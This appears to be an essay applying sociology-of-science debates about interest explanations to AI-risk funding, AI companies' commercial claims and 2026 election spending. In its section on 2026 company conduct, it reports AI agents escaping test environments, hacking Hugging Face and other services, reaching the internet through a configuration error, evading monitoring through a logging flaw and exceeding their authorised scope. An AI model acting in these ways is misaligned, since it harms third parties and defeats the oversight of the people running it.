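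The weak conclusion is harder to escape, and the Edinburgh school's own work supports it. In a 1977 passage quoted by Ylikoski, Barnes said of the quarrel between the biometricians and the Mendelians that analysts should always look first to technical factors and professional interests. This is a sensible rule and quite unlike the popular picture of the school. He then reported that the two sides' differences in training and skill were too small to account for their theories in this case, so wider social interests had to explain the rest. By 1981 MacKenzie was giving skills considerably more weight in explaining the same quarrel. He may simply have learned more about it. But the earlier explanation, which relied heavily on politics, had seemed as complete as the later one, which relied less on politics and more on skills. If the fit had been a demanding test, at least one of these explanations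 should have looked wrong at the time.

### The cider works

An invented case shows how little a good fit can mean. The largest cider works in a county employs a chemist, who concludes that cider is safe if a barrel contains no more than four milligrams of lead, and recommends this as the legal limit. The works has modern presses, and its cider contains one milligram per barrel, while cider from the small farms, which have old presses with lead fittings, contains ten.

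One sociologist says the works had an interest in strict regulation, since a limit of four milligrams would put the farms out of business. Another says it had an interest in lax regulation, since some doctors wanted to ban cider with any lead in it, and a ban would have closed the works too. Each describes the works accurately and identifies an interest that the chemist's conclusion serves. Between them, they could explain almost any limit she recommended, since the first could easily have explained two milligrams and the second twelve.

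Some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. Ylikoski thinks every explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative, and illustrates this with an old joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A prison priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of grocery stores. Similarly, the first sociologist may be explaining why the chemist recommended four milligrams rather than twelve, and the second why she recommended four rather than none. If so, both could be right.

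But suppose they really do disagree about which interest mattered more. The act can't settle this if it serves both interests. Ylikoski says the analyst then needs evidence from occasions when the interests conflict. Imagine that the farms buy better presses and get down to three milligrams, and the county considers lowering the limit to two. If the works mainly wants to be rid of the farms, it should welcome the proposal, which would shut them out again. If it mainly fears a ban, it should resist, because two is closer to zero. The order of events matters too. If doctors first called for a ban a year after the chemist finished her report, fear of a ban cannot have influenced it.

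Both sociologists also have to connect the works' interest to the chemist's belief. Her notebooks might show that she had arrived at four milligrams while working in a hospital, before the works hired her. In that case, neither interest explains why she believed it. The works' interest might explain why it hired her instead of a colleague who thought any lead was dangerous, and so why the county heard her figure instead of his. Ylikoski calls this a filtering explanation, in which the people who control a piece of work let through what suits them. Those who do the work need not share that interest or even know about it.

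### Yearley on two kinds of cognitive interest

Attributions are also easy to fit because the word "interest" covers so much. In 1982 the sociologist Steve Yearley published an article on the ambiguities in interest theory, particularly the relationship between "epistemological" and "sociological" cognitive interests. The interest in technical control that Habermas described is epistemological, because he thought people could not do natural science without it. A sociological interest, such as Pearson's wish to compare the inheritance of different characteristics, belongs to only some people.

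Barnes's general argument that people make knowledge for a purpose was about the first kind, and Ylikoski thinks that almost everybody who studied science accepted it by the 1990s. But Pearson and Yule both wanted to predict and control things, so this shared purpose cannot explain why they disagreed. Ylikoski, citing Yearley, says that Barnes's thesis needs a further theory about the specific goals of specific scientists, and that Barnes and his colleagues never supplied one. They worked out the goals afresh for each case.

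A reader who accepts the general claim may accept a particular one too easily. Everyone can agree that Pearson had some purpose in devising a coefficient. That is no evidence that he had it because of his class, but the word "interest" is used for both claims.

Ylikoski admits that if every goal counts as an interest, the claim that interests shape science is close to trivial. He still thinks the claim is worth making, because it encourages historians to ask why scientists have their technical goals, which most historians had taken for granted. That is a good reason to look for interests, but it does not guarantee that historians will find them. Ylikoski also warns against tracing every scientific disagreement to conflicting interests, since scientists may disagree because they have seen different data or trusted different instruments.

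### Callon and Law on changing people's interests

Michel Callon and John Law raised another difficulty in "On Interests and Their Transformation" (1982). Sociologists had been writing as if scientists' interests were already formed when they entered a dispute. Callon and Law thought that scientists spend much of their time trying to change what other people want or think would benefit them. They called this enrolment, and regarded a person's interests at any moment as the temporary result of earlier enrolment.

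Callon's 1984 paper has the best-known example. Three marine biologists wanted to try a Japanese method of raising scallops in the bay of St Brieuc in Brittany, where stocks were falling. They needed the fishermen to leave the young scallops alone, so they told them that restocking the bay was in the fishermen's own long-term interest. The fishermen's representatives agreed, but one Christmas Eve a number of fishermen dredged up the protected scallops. Callon treats enrolment as a process that is never finished and can fail, as it did here.

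A sociologist who arrived early and wrote that the fishermen had an interest in restocking would have been repeating the biologists' claim. This example illustrates Woolgar's third complaint and shows that it is serious. The biologists may even have been right that restocking would have made the fishermen better off. But the fishermen also wanted money at Christmas, so a sociologist who relied on the biologists' account of their interests would have expected the wrong thing.

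Even so, it is hard to explain that night without mentioning an interest that the fishermen had before the biologists arrived. Golinski notes that Shapin raised the same difficulty for Latour's account of networks. So Callon and Law have given historians a reason to find out when and from whom somebody acquired an interest, but not a reason to stop attributing interests.

For Pearson, this means asking whether he wanted to compare the inheritance of different characteristics before he had a coefficient for doing so, or whether the coefficient gave him the idea. In 1898, two years before he published the coefficient, he was already writing about Galton's law as a possible basis for the whole theory of heredity, so the goal seems to have come first.

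### The objection that survives

The weak version of Woolgar's objection is right that an analyst cannot justify attributing an interest by showing that it fits the belief it is meant to explain. The strong version is wrong, because other evidence can justify the attribution. The weak version is only a minor problem for MacKenzie's account of why Pearson wanted a common scale, because the evidence for that goal includes its date, the tables Pearson printed and how he handled awkward results. It is a much more serious problem for the claim that Pearson's class drew him to eugenics.

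Ylikoski's analysis adds reasons to be wary of class interests in particular. He argues that an interest can guide what people do only if they are aware of it. Pearson need not have thought of himself as promoting the professional middle class, and if he never did, its interest could not have entered into his reasoning. That interest could still have affected which ideas prospered, for example if professional people bought eugenic books and ignored others. But this would be a filtering explanation of why eugenics spread, and Pearson might have believed in it for some other reason.

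The other reason is that a class is not organised to pursue anything. Ylikoski distinguishes interests that each member of a group can pursue alone from interests that the members can pursue only together. A doctor can raise his own fees, but he can't raise the standing of all professional men by himself, and if others manage it, he benefits whether he helped or not. A state or a firm has officers who can act for it, so it is easier to say what it is pursuing.

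The Edinburgh authors seem to have reached a similar view by doing more case studies. Ylikoski reports that sociologists of scientific knowledge stopped referring to class interests after the start of the 1980s, because doing so had turned out to be of little use in explaining scientific episodes in detail. MacKenzie and Shapin kept writing about interests for years afterwards but left out class.

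## Research funding and views of AI risk

Funding is better documented than class. A grant has a date, an amount and a named recipient, so anyone who suspects that funding explains a researcher's beliefs can often find out who paid. People who think fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown point out that a few rich donors have paid for much of the research and policy work on it. Others reply that technology companies pay for much of academic AI research, which might explain why many professors are calm about AI risk, or why they prefer problems with a technical fix.

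### The donors behind AI safety

People usually have in mind two donors, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave $1 million about a decade ago to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2021. The couple are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

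Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, security and building up the field has grown quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

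The share of the field this represents depends on what one counts. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives the following figures, many of which are its compilers' best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
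| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56 per cent in 2026. The rows overlap slightly and exclude government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

A different calculation gives a much lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2024, about twenty times as much as on AI safety. That would put AI safety spending at $450–750 million and Coefficient's $168 million at between 22 and 37 per cent of it, though the $168 million seems to leave out policy grants. Coefficient acknowledges that it and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, are a "concentrated share"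 of the field's philanthropy. Most of Coefficient's own money also comes from Good Ventures. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, with only a little over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures.

Some of the newer money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake that Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at around $130 billion. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. She also notes that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Scrutiny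 of AI companies may therefore come to depend on how much those companies are worth. It would be hard to predict from the source of this money alone whether its recipients would be worried or calm about AI risk.

### Policy fellows in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Fortune (2023) repeated the story within days. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI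 policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded new policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as a priority.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also thought the licensing rules some of these experts favoured would protect the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with which the donors had ties. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He called the idea that its funders or grantees had financial motives "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put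 any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. In early 2025 the couple moved the shares, which Forbes India later valued at about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle.

Horizon's director said that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. These statements can all be true, because an organisation has less reason to test applicants' beliefs when its advertisement has already attracted people who hold them.

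The critics in the article objected mainly that Congress was hearing one set of worries more often than others. None of them said that a fellow had become worried about AI in return for a salary, a claim that would be harder to support.

### Company money in universities

The best-known study of company funding is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for scientists who might oppose rules on second-hand smoke. The Abdallas compared the tobacco industry's research funding with that of fourteen technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

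They listed the 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of the fourteen.

| Professors | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as share of known | Yes, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
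| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

They then also counted student funding and past jobs with the companies, including internships. On this wider measure, 84 per cent of the professors whose history they could establish had a tie to the companies, as did 97 per cent of those who had written on ethics.

The 97 per cent figure that critics of the industry like to quote leaves out sixteen of the forty-nine ethics professors because their histories were unknown. A single internship listed on a web page was enough to count a professor as having ties, while ruling ties out required a fairly complete record of their career, so the method was bound to leave out more people without ties than with them. The true share with ties could be anywhere from 65 to 98 per cent. The table also gives little sign that companies sought out people who write about ethics. Among professors with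 known funding, the ethics professors had received company grants at the same rate as AI professors in general.

The Abdallas recorded who had taken money, but did not measure what those people concluded. They say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics and do not doubt the integrity of individual researchers. They think researchers change their questions to suit what companies will fund, and absorb a company's outlook through repeated contact with it. This is plausible, but *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes, in defining a conflict of interest, that having one does not imply acting on it. The ethics papers concerned fairness and other social effects, so the Abdallas' study is only indirect evidence about beliefs in catastrophe.

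More recent figures look much smaller. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded less than 2 per cent of the papers in 2015, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded 51 per cent. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones because the Abdallas' table permanently counts a professor who won a single Google award in 2010 as funded, while her later papers have no reason to mention the award. Acknowledgements also miss unreported support, and the sample lacks NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

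Research on social media comes closer to measuring a link between money and content. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and most of those papers did not mention them. Papers with such ties were less likely to focus on the effects of the platforms' own large-scale features. Companies may have steered researchers away from that subject or preferred to work with people who were already studying something else. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that collaboration can also give academics data they could not otherwise get, so a researcher with no company grant might still have reason to stay on good terms with companies.

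### Geraci on promises and prestige

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, linked predictions about AI to research funding before most of these grants existed. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he discussed popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to leave their bodies and live on as minds in machines. Geraci compared these promises to Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He argued that the promises also brought prestige to robotics and AI and helped researchers make a case for funding.

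In Geraci's argument, researchers hope to get funding, so they have an interest in the public thinking their field is momentous. A machine that might kill everyone is at least as momentous as one that offers eternal life, so this interest fits either prediction, much as the cider works' interests fitted almost any limit on lead. It might explain why someone makes a grand claim about AI instead of a modest one, but it can't explain why one person predicts paradise and another predicts ruin. Geraci's argument would be easier to check if it implied that researchers make bolder predictions in popular books than among colleagues who have no grants to give.

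### Persuasion, selection and amplification

Suppose a survey found that researchers with grants from worried donors were much more worried than other researchers. This could happen in at least three ways.

The grants may have changed the researchers' minds. Someone paid to study AI catastrophe reads the arguments for it every week and would find it awkward to conclude that the problem is not real. If this happens often, researchers should become more worried after their first grant, those who depend most on one donor should change most, and some should become less worried when the money ends. Professors with company grants should also become less worried.

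Alternatively, the donor may have picked people who already agreed. Imagine that sixty worried and forty unworried researchers apply to a fund, which gives grants to thirty of the worried and five of the unworried. About 86 per cent of its grantees are then worried, compared with 46 per cent of the applicants it turned down, even though no grant has changed anybody's opinion. The gap between the grantees and the whole profession would be larger, because worried people were more likely to apply. If selection explains the difference, it should already appear in what people wrote before they were funded, and it should persist after they lose a grant.

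There is some direct evidence of selection. In one call for proposals, Coefficient Giving told applicants that knowing the perspective behind its grants would probably improve their chances. The suggested reading included an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI likely ends in AI takeover. Coefficient Giving added that many strong applicants would disagree with its staff. Donors also select on grounds unrelated to AI. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving said that some conservative groups might do useful policy work but not suit Good Ventures. On the industry side, the Abdalla and Abdalla paper has a section on how companies find "receptive academics", which describes selection more than persuasion.

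The last possibility is that money makes existing believers more numerous in the field and easier to hear. Suppose 100 researchers each write one article a year about the future of AI, and 20 of them are worried about it. A donor then pays ten of the worried researchers to write full time, and they produce five articles each. Worried researchers now write 60 of the 140 articles, so their share rises from 20 to 43 per cent, although no one has changed their mind. If the donor stopped paying, the extra articles would stop, but the researchers' opinions would stay the same. Like selection, this is a filtering explanation in Ylikoski's sense.

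Amplification has the best evidence, since the donors say they are trying to create jobs and train people. Coefficient Giving reports that BlueDot Impact, which it funds, has trained more than 4,500 people in online courses. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient Giving also supports, says that 80 per cent of its former students go on to work in AI safety and security. Most of them presumably already had some concern about AI when they applied.

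These effects can combine. If a student takes a course because a donor paid for it and is convinced by the arguments she hears there, both the money and the arguments helped cause her belief. The relative importance of these effects may also change as the field grows. When a field pays badly, few people join it unless they already believe in it. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some of the people this attracts will have had no firm opinion about AI risk, so money can more easily influence their views.

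### Arguments older than the grants

The main arguments for worrying about AI predate this funding. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces modern AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with effective altruism as a strong influence on its later course. Both men were writing about the dangers of advanced AI by the early 2000s, more than ten years before Tuna and Moskovitz made their first large gift in the field.

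The donors seem to have funded work on AI risk because they already believed in the risk. Coefficient says that theoretical arguments convinced it, and Tuna and Moskovitz have spent a great deal on a cause they could have ignored. This is strong evidence against the idea that somebody invented the fear of AI to win grants, but much weaker evidence against the idea that grants later spread the fear, because an old argument can go unread until somebody pays people to develop it.

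In 2015, most AI research already did not address the possibility of catastrophe, and companies funded fewer than one in fifty of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas counted. Company grants are therefore very unlikely to have started researchers' neglect of the subject, though they may have helped to preserve it.

Further progress would require comparing what individual researchers wrote before and after their first grant. Much of the material exists, since Coefficient publishes many of its grants and researchers publish their opinions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for beliefs about AI risk, although medical researchers have long measured how industry money relates to the conclusions of drug trials.

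### The collapse of the Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund looks like a natural experiment. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up the fund in February 2022, and by August it had awarded roughly $32 million for work on AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund closed, and grantees risked having to return recent payments. If the money had been sustaining their beliefs, some of them should have become less worried about AI risk over the next year or so.

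No one appears to have surveyed the grantees' views before and after, so whether this happened is unknown. The fates of individual organisations are weak evidence. AI Impacts, for example, had a $250,000 Future Fund grant to survey AI researchers about when machines would outperform people. It carried on, which fits the view that the fund had chosen people who were already committed. But it also fits the view that grants produce beliefs, because in 2023 AI Impacts received $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is very worried about AI.

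Even a good survey would have been hard to interpret. The fund had existed for only nine months, which is not long for a salary to change someone's beliefs. Other money arrived soon afterwards, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies launched since the start of 2023. The biggest problem is that OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy. Many people with no connection to FTX became more worried about AI in the following months, so a grantee whose worry stayed the same might still have lost some of the conviction the money had given him.

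### A prize for disagreement

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on how soon AI would match human abilities, and how likely it was that people would then lose control of it with catastrophic results. Several of the six winning essays argued for less worry. One claimed that financial markets showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI within thirty years, and another estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that AI systems would deceive their makers in the way many researchers feared.

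This counts against the view that the organisation pays only for agreement. But the prizes came to about half a per cent of the roughly $46 million it spent on AI safety that year, and a critic could call them a cheap way to look open-minded. The essays also did not obviously change its direction. The head of its AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, which Coefficient Giving attributes largely to rapid technical progress, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and the grantmaking head's own daily use of AI. Someone with no grants to give could also find these reasons persuasive.

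A single prize is also a poor guide to the effects of regular funding, because nobody can live on it for long. Nobody seems to have studied whether writing a sceptical essay made it easier or harder for the winners to get their next grant or job, which would be more useful to know.

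## AI companies' commercial interests and what they say about risk

AI companies have far more money at stake than any grant recipient. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at about $65 billion a year, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion that May, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Some people say AI companies exaggerate AI's dangers, either to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out rivals. Others say the companies play down the dangers to avoid regulation and delay.

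### The charge of exaggeration

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, gave the best-known version of this charge in a 2023 essay for the firm. He used an old story about the American prohibition of alcohol, in which Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thought AI regulation had both kinds of supporter and that the bootleggers usually got what they wanted, namely "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, comes to control the rules that should restrain it. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 banking crisis and after which the biggest banks grew much bigger.

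Andreessen also suspected AI developers of boasting, since saying that their work might destroy the world implies that it is extremely important.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made a similar accusation that year. According to Business Insider, he said the biggest technology companies hoped to bring about strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

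These critics accuse the companies of different things. Business Insider took Ng to mean that the companies were lying. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others "truly believe" AI may threaten civilisation, but that their policies would make Anthropic a lot of money "regardless of motive". This argument concerns who benefits, not what caused the belief. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a potential bootlegger but allowed that his appeal for regulation "may well be altruistic".

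Anthropic rejected the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

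This is a good answer to Sacks's complaint about startups, but it doesn't rule out an attempt by Anthropic to burden large rivals. Anthropic had published a safety policy since 2023, so the law required less of it than of any big company that hadn't. Still, a duty to publish a document is unlikely to drive Google or Meta out of the market. A licensing agency would be a better tool for that. When the argument resumed in August 2026, Sacks focused on the possibility of licensing and warned of "long queues" of models awaiting approval.

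The advertising version does not easily explain why some investors object to the warnings. Gavin Baker, the investor whose remarks started the August argument, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres. If he was right, the warnings were bad advertising for the industry, though they may still have been good advertising for Anthropic, whose revenue was more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Kahn attributes much of that growth to demand for its coding tools, and a firm that wants such tools may see a warning about their power as a reason to buy them. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

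### The charge of playing danger down

Many critics of the industry see the opposite problem. *Big AI is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms*, a 2026 news report, covers a paper that calls the industry's power "so corrosive" that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused a pro-industry political fund of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone.

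People who dismiss the danger can also have money at stake. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. Andreessen's firm profits if the companies it backs can grow without waiting for a regulator. If people should discount the views of those paid to be alarmed, as he argues, they should also discount his.

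The fund's strategist, Zac Moffatt, answered that it supported candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. So the fund does not present itself as opposing all rules. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours regulation, thinks public fear has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule. She says in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

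Kak may well be right, but her account raises Woolgar's problem, because protecting profits could explain a company's support for regulation as well as its opposition. Andreessen suggested a possible solution when he told readers to watch what AI developers do rather than what they say.

### What companies did in 2026

Conduct can test these explanations only if we say beforehand what each one rules out. A company that exaggerates danger to advertise its products would talk about the danger but seldom give up sales because of it. A company that does so to shut out rivals would back rules that cost its rivals more than itself, and would not slow down alone. A company that plays danger down would disclose little, resist binding rules and abandon safety promises once they became expensive. Costly acts are the most informative, because a company that was only talking would avoid them.

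OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 is the most useful case. That month, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical hacking abilities. It slowed the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

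Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

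In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and some of them escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI published these findings in October.

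The pauses count against the idea that OpenAI simply plays danger down. It could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, but it didn't have to tell the public that its agents had found further ways out. The pauses also count against the idea that OpenAI invented its fears to hamper rivals, because a company doing that wouldn't have slowed itself down while its rivals carried on. The advertising explanation fits better, because the announcements also publicised how capable the models were, and AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that Astra reached customers less than a month after the August warning.

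OpenAI did not say how much the pauses cost. The pauses can also be explained without assuming that its executives fear catastrophe, because any company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has good commercial reasons to prevent a repeat. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, telling reporters that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again".

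Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more costly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one the company had held back and admitted that its new requirements slowed releases. OpenAI gave up sales of the model while competitors were still releasing theirs. The decision could also be called advertising, but only if the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. Fear of liability is again a possible reason, since business customers would object to an agent that exceeded its instructions.

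Anthropic moved in the other direction in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change protected its revenue and harmed only its reputation. People who think Anthropic plays down danger would have expected it to drop an expensive commitment, as would people who think its warnings are insincere. A company that was sincerely worried might have done the same, reasoning that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. The episode is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

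In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did. That carries some risk for Anthropic, because outsiders may find embarrassing things. In October, for example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that two outside groups reviewing OpenAI's systems had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. But slowing the whole industry would do Anthropic little harm if it stayed in front. Mises Wire complained that Anthropic wanted a pause "while they of course are in the lead", and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter regulation would entrench the company.

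If the capture explanation of Amodei's proposal is right, the leading companies should have welcomed the proposal and those behind should have objected. Altman agreed with Amodei, as expected. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose models trailed theirs, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted OpenAI with Meta in August. But Elon Musk, whose AI company was also behind, wrote "Dario is right", which doesn't fit the capture explanation.

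Zuckerberg gave up nothing by making his statement, and it is what one would expect from someone playing down danger. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also cited Meta's decision to delay a model. The delay may have put Meta at some disadvantage, but it also gave him an argument that companies could manage without an agreement.

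OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This doesn't fit a wish to avoid all regulation, but it could fit a wish to shut out smaller rivals. The call commits OpenAI to almost nothing until someone drafts a law, and that law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, or much weaker. OpenAI's motive is therefore hard to judge without the details.

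### Money in the midterm elections

In the 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money but must spend it independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light national regulation in place of differing state laws, while Public First wanted stricter oversight.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
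| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which is based on Federal Election Commission records examined before the vote. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races had not yet been called. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

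According to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, the $125 million is the network's own total for the second half of 2025, but the main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The donations HR NEWS could identify included $25 million from the Brockmans and $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz in 2025.

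Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which makes its record look better than it was. Most of its candidates in close races lost, and it spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. Its most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a June primary in that state. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In November, however, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

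Smaller groups also spent money on elections. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Guardrails Alliance, which opposes industry-backed candidates, spent more than $1 million against two current or aspiring members of Congress, both of whom lost.

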